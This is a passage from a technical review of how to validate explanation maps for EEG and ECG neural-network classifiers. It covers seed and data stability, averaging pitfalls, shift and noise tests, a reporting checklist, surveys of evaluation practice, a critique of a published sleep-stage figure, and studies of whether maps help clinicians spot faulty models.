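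It also helps to change the random seed and the data separately. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) did this with molecular data from corals, using gradients to select the most important features. When only the seed changed, the selected sets overlapped no more than random ones (0.00–0.06 on a stability index where identical sets score 1). When only the training samples changed, the index rose to 0.13–0.30, so the selection depended more on the initial weights than on the data. Thirteen samples is an extreme case, but many EEG studies have only a few dozen people, and the same comparison would take little extra work.

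#### Three designs and 120 runs

Few biosignal studies have repeated training as thoroughly as Yau, Center and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering EEG Patterns Consistently Associated with Cybersickness Discomfort*. They recorded the EEG of 29 people who listened to tones while using virtual reality, and trained networks to tell from the 0.8 seconds after a tone whether the person felt discomfort. They trained EEGNet and two transformers in 40 combinations of network and settings, using three seeds for each combination, which made 120 runs.

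Integrated Gradients repeatedly highlighted the same electrodes, especially LLPf, at the left front of the head, but the timing was less consistent. At LLPf, one transformer's map highlighted 240 to 440 ms after the tone and the other's highlighted about 160 to 200 ms. Grad-CAM on EEGNet highlighted 160 to 240 ms. Because the explanation method also differed, the difference between EEGNet and the transformers can't be attributed to the networks alone.

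The recurring electrodes may still not reflect discomfort. The researchers drew their maps from people for whom a network exceeded 75% accuracy after extra training on that person's data. Many people reported discomfort throughout or not at all, and a network can score well on them by always giving the same answer. On people who reported periods both with and without discomfort, average balanced accuracy never exceeded 57.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps from the few successful cases in this group did highlight similar electrodes, which is the study's most encouraging result.

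Yau and colleagues then repeated the work on 36 other people with different equipment, and found similar regions and an overlapping early period. This test is valuable but loose, because the electrode layouts differed. The comparison was therefore between broad regions, and they did not estimate how often these would match by chance. The top five electrodes for discomfort in the second dataset also included F8 and Fp2, at the right front of the head.

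### Another session with the same person

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the application of XAI methods in EEG-based systems*, asked whether an explanation from one day still holds on another. They used SEED, a dataset in which 15 people watched emotional film clips in three sessions. For each second, their network took a measure of signal strength in five frequency bands at 62 electrodes, or 310 values in total. They trained it on one session and explained its correct decisions in that session and in a new one.

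Apicella and colleagues deleted values in order of importance, using either each example's own map or the average map from the training session. With each example's own map from LRP, Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT, accuracy fell quickly in both the training session and the new one. It fell faster in the new session, which they attribute to less confident decisions that are easier to overturn, rather than to better maps.

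With the average map, accuracy fell much more slowly. When whole frequency bands were deleted, the average order was about as good as a random one. A method that explains individual decisions well can therefore fail to show which bands are important in general. The paper shows the curves for only one person and states that the others were similar.

This result is relevant to the many EEG papers that publish only an average scalp map. The failure may have occurred because the important values vary from second to second. Evidence for one emotion can also count against another, so the values may have cancelled out if they were averaged across emotions. The paper does not describe separate averages for each emotion.

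### What averaging hides

Averaging maps reduces random error, by a factor of ten for 100 maps if their errors are independent. However, the average may not resemble any of the individual maps.

Suppose a classifier detects imagined hand movement in two ways. In half of the epochs, activity at C3 supports the decision and activity at C4 counts against it. In the other half, the reverse is true. Cz contributes a little in every epoch, and the scores at Fz are only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

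| Electrode | First half of epochs | Second half | Average | Average of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cz | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fz | noise | noise | about 0 | 0.48 |

The average map ranks Cz first, although Cz is not the most important electrode in any epoch. Averaging absolute scores makes C3 and C4 visible again, but it also makes Fz look almost as important, because noise no longer cancels out. Neither map shows that there are two patterns, but separate averages for each class and each type of decision would, as would a histogram of the scores at C3. Counting how often each electrode ranks in the top five, as Yau and colleagues also did, is useful too.

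Averaging maps across epochs works only if the event occurs at the same time in every epoch. A sleep spindle can occur anywhere in a 30-second epoch. If perfectly accurate maps each highlight the one second containing a spindle, their average is a nearly flat line at about 1/30 of the original height, and a reader would conclude that timing doesn't matter. Averaging also blurs the response to a stimulus if its timing varies. When a 50 ms peak is equally likely to fall anywhere within a 200 ms range, the average is a bump 250 ms wide and a quarter as high.

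Aligning the maps on the event before averaging solves this when the event is easy to detect, as the R peak is in an ECG. It's also best to average within each person before averaging across people, or whoever has the most epochs will dominate the result.

### Shift the epoch or add a little noise

If the start of an epoch moves by 40 ms and the classifier's output stays the same, the highlighting on a spindle should move by 40 ms too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) score this by comparing the map of each shifted signal with an equally shifted copy of the original map. The score is the average cosine similarity over all shifts, and 1 is perfect. As in the randomisation tests, rank correlation would be safer for smooth maps with no negative values.

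Their ECG illustration wraps the end of the signal around to the beginning. In real recordings, this usually creates a jump at the join. It's better to cut a new epoch from the continuous recording, starting slightly later, and compare the part the two epochs share. For Grad-CAM, the shift should be a multiple of the step between map points, which is four samples in the sleep network.

The test is only valid if the shift leaves the classifier's output largely unchanged. If a network detects a response 300 ms after a stimulus, its output may correctly change when the response moves to 400 ms.

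#### Aligning a resting heartbeat

*Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* uses a person's resting ECG as the reference for Integrated Gradients, which first has to be aligned with the recording to be explained. The method tries every shift of the resting ECG within one heartbeat and keeps the best match, defined as the shift that gives the largest sum of sample-by-sample products of the two signals.

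The researchers tested this on 54 people doing seven activities, from sitting to running, with a network that identified the activity with 98.5% accuracy. They divided the interval between R peaks into quarters and added up the scores in each. The two middle quarters, which roughly contain the T and P waves, scored highest, and the parts around the QRS complex scored low. They argue that this is plausible because exercise changes the T and P waves most.

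The choice of reference could produce some of this pattern by itself. A well-aligned QRS complex differs little from the reference, so it gets a low score even if the network relies on it. The method also shifts the resting ECG without stretching it. If the heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and 150 while running, and the first R peaks line up, the second resting peak comes at 1.0 seconds, halfway between the runner's beats at 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, which creates a large false difference in the middle quarters. Despite its title, the paper reports no numerical test of whether the scores stay the same when the recording shifts.

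#### Noise

For the noise test, the user makes one or preferably several copies of the signal and adds noise with about a hundredth of the signal's power to each. The user then confirms that the class probability hardly changes and compares the maps. If the maps differ greatly, a paper should not present any single map as the explanation, though their average may be usable.

Passing a shift or noise test is weak evidence that a map reflects the network, because a map can be stable for other reasons. A "map" that just copies the raw voltage moves exactly with every shift. If independent noise with 1% of the signal's variance is added, the copy's correlation with the original is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995.

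## Report the checks and judge a published map

The table lists the checks in a practical order for one trained classifier, starting with those that take little compute and can make later checks unnecessary. The compute estimates assume a sleep epoch with 30 segments.

| Check | Cost | Can catch | Misses | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for each class, in new people | None | A classifier that never learned the class | Shortcuts present in all the data | Accuracy is close to chance |
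| Resolution (Grad-CAM) | Arithmetic | Claims too fine for the map | Errors in the scores | The event is shorter than two map steps, or the network has already merged the electrodes |
| Fit and repeated seeds (LIME) | 20,000 classifier runs (20 seeds, 1,000 copies each) | Sampling noise, a poor surrogate | Misleading replacement values | The fit is poor, or the top segments keep changing after you add copies |
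| Raw amplitude as the map | Seconds | Agreement with physiology that comes from amplitude alone | Whether the classifier really uses amplitude | Amplitude matches the expected region equally well: drop the claim about physiology, not the map |
| Random weights and shuffled labels | 50 maps per epoch (five layers, ten draws) and two training runs | Maps that barely depend on what the network learned | Maps that depend on the network but highlight the wrong place | The maps stay as similar as those of two trained networks, although the class scores have changed |
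| Removing the highlighted signal | About 3,000 classifier runs (15 steps, 100 random orders, two replacements) | Maps that don't predict the classifier's behaviour | Whether the signal is physiology or a shortcut | The highlighted segments matter no more than random ones |
| A second explanation method | Minutes to hours | An error in at least one map | Errors that both methods share | The maps conflict and removing signal doesn't settle which is right |
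| Retraining, other people and sessions | Five or more training runs | Results peculiar to one network or person | Shortcuts present in all the data | The highlight moves: limit the claim to the network or person tested |
| A known answer | Two or more training runs, plus preparing the signals | Methods that miss a feature the network uses, or highlight one it ignores | Faults that appear only with other kinds of feature | The map highlights the planted feature just as strongly when the network ignores it |

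The known-answer test comes last because it takes the most preparation. However, it mainly tests an explanation method on a type of network, so a laboratory can run it once and use the result for many later maps.

Trying many methods until one passes a check defeats the purpose of the check. If a useless map has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one pass. A paper should therefore state how many methods and settings the researchers tried.

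### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge a map of a biosignal:

- whether the claim is about use, difference or disease
- the number of people and epochs in each class, the channels, sampling rate, filters and scaling, and whether the test included only new people
- the model's accuracy for each class
- which output the map explains, whether that is before or after the softmax, and any later step that can change the decision
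- for Grad-CAM, the layer, the time between map points, the receptive field, and whether the layer still separates the electrodes
- for LIME, the segment boundaries, number of copies, replacement probability, kernel width, random seeds, and the surrogate's fit on new masks
- the replacement values or reference input, for any method that needs them
- whether the figure shows signed or absolute scores, and any smoothing or clipping
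- the rule for selecting the epochs shown, and how many epochs were eligible
- maps of wrong decisions as well as correct ones, chosen by the same rule
- the result of every check, including failures, next to the value expected by chance.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a more general ten-item checklist in July 2026. Much of it overlaps with the list above: the output, the parts that receive scores, the reference input, the replacement values, sampling and seeds, a randomisation test, and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. It usefully adds that researchers should state which mathematical guarantees their method satisfies, such as scores that add up to the change in output, and which known faults are likely in their setting.

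But the checklist's ten items don't include accuracy, the rule for selecting examples, or maps of wrong decisions. A paper could comply fully and still show only its best map. The faithfulness item doesn't require a chance level either. One of the worked examples, for an image classifier, gives an insertion score of 0.74 with no score for a random insertion order, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good.

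### How far practice falls short

In November 2021, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal searched for papers that applied neural networks to EEG. They found 5,951, of which 65 mentioned interpretability or explainability. Only 33 of those, less than 0.6% of the total, used an explanation method and met the review's criteria. The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that included a gradient map without using the search terms. Most of the EEG studies showed a single example or one person's average. The most common method was plain gradients, whose maps changed little under randomisation in the researchers' own simulation.

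More recently, *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024) found 213 papers in an August 2023 search. These papers cover scans and health records as well as ECGs.

| How the paper evaluated its explanations | Papers |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 92 |
| Comparison with earlier literature | 79 |
| A quantitative test | 27 |
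| Expert opinion | 23 |

Some papers appear in more than one row. ECG was the most common data type among the 92 papers with no evaluation. Those 92 include 11 that applied Grad-CAM to ECGs and four that applied LIME. Among the 27 papers with a quantitative test, the review lists only one with a sanity check of whether the explanation depends on the model.

Of the 121 papers with some form of evaluation, only one reported that the explanation contradicted the evidence used to judge it. This suggests that the evaluations were too easy to pass. Salih and colleagues point out that researchers can choose earlier findings that match their maps. They also note that many factors affect a complex condition such as heart failure, so two different explanations may both agree with the literature.

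*The Emerging Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in EEG-Based Autism Research* (Martelli, Colella and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies up to November 2025. Among the ways these studies evaluated their explanations, it lists one use of ROAR and no randomisation tests. It also lists a correlation of 0.80 with a clinical autism score in 15 adults, which is somewhat relevant to a claim about disease but doesn't show that the map was faithful.

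Martelli and colleagues ask future studies for at least one robustness analysis and, where feasible, validation on independent data. That would be an improvement, but one robustness analysis is a weak requirement, since even a map that copies the raw voltage can pass a noise test.

ECG research has similar gaps. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, from July 2026, cites a systematic review of 45 studies, which found that explainable AI for ECG had not been validated well enough for deployment. The checks are practical. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) evaluated 12 attribution methods on more than 1.5 million ECG maps. According to Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, the tests covered agreement between methods, self-consistency, dependence on the model's weights and sensitivity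 to perturbation. *Signal or noise?* concluded that current methods have limited reliability and should be used with caution in high-stakes clinical settings.

Some newer papers report more numbers but still draw conclusions that are too strong. *Effiformer*, a July 2026 paper on detecting seizures from EEG, gives three scores for its SHAP maps. One is a masking score of 0.18, where lower is better. The rapid loss of confidence under masking doesn't rule out "background statistical regularities" as the reason for the model's high sensitivity, although the paper argues that it does. Masking a shortcut would also lower the confidence of a model that relied on it. Another score shows that 89.2% of the attribution fell between 3 and 12 Hz, the range the paper associates with seizures. To interpret this, readers need to know how much of the signal's power is in that range.

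### Judging one published figure

Sandhu and colleagues published a figure with five Integrated Gradients maps from people without sleep apnoea, one for each sleep stage. Each panel shows a 30-second epoch, with the scores in orange and the strength of the stage's characteristic frequency band as a dashed line.

The paper reports many of the items on the list: accuracy by stage, which output was explained, the all-zero reference input, the number of integration steps and public code. It also discloses how the researchers selected the epochs, but not clearly, first calling them "representative" and then explaining that they are the highest-scoring of the correctly classified epochs. The N2 example has a correlation of 0.270 with the frequency band, compared with a group average of 0.094.

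Picking the best epoch can make a useless map look good. Suppose a map is unrelated to the frequency band, and its correlations are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 1,000 independent epochs would typically have a correlation of about 0.32, and the best of 10,000 about 0.38. The standard deviation is invented, but 10,000 epochs is realistic, since this group had 10,236 N2 epochs.

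The paper's reading of the maps is also hard to prove wrong. It counts the wake panel as agreement because the scores are concentrated where alpha rhythm is strong, and it counts the diffuse scores in the REM panel as agreement because REM sleep has mixed activity. The paper also advises caution with maps of poorly classified stages, yet it uses the panel for deep sleep (N3), which this network classified poorly, as evidence of physiological alignment.

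A second figure shows people with severe apnoea. The paper says the mild and moderate groups have intermediate patterns, "confirming a systematic relationship" between severity and explanation quality. Its results for N3 contradict this, because the average correlation was lower in the mild group than in the severe one.

A reader can conclude from the figure that the scores moderately followed alpha strength in one correctly classified wake epoch, but not that this is typical or that the network relies on alpha rhythm. Sandhu and colleagues had already calculated a correlation for every epoch, so they could have shown epochs near the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile for each stage, plus some misclassified epochs. Another researcher could use the public code to run the missing tests with raw amplitude, random weights and signal removal.

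### Do maps help clinicians notice a faulty model?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from medical images, and it isn't encouraging. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

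Both beneficial results came from systems designed to counter overreliance, such as one that presented contrasting explanations. In one of the two studies that found harm, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases that the researchers had deliberately misclassified. That figure alone doesn't show how much the explanations contributed, since clinicians might have followed the AI nearly as often without them. In the other, which tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer images, more detailed explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy. The study with mixed results found that explanations raised confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

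Two larger image studies found that the maps had little effect on decisions. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans without AI, then with its prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In the other, a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM maps during clinical work, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

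These experiments mostly test whether clinicians notice a wrong answer in a particular case. It is harder to notice that a model relies on a shortcut, because a shortcut often gives the right answer. The dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues tested this more directly, but with photographs and without clinicians. SmoothGrad maps made the participants more cautious but did not lead them to reject the faulty classifiers.

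For signals, the evidence is mostly about clinicians' opinions. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* reports interviews about ECG software with 23 clinicians in England, who valued explanations but did not consider them essential if the system was accurate. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes usability studies in which clinicians found ECG maps "somewhat helpful", usually as reassurance rather than as a reason to change a patient's care. This reassurance may not be a benefit if clinicians find the maps equally reassuring when the model is wrong.

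The small LIME study by Neves and colleagues measured readers' performance on ECGs, but not whether they could identify a faulty model. A direct test would show cardiologists predictions from ECG networks, some with a planted shortcut, randomly assign which cardiologists also see maps, and ask which networks they would use. Varam and colleagues have already built suitable networks.
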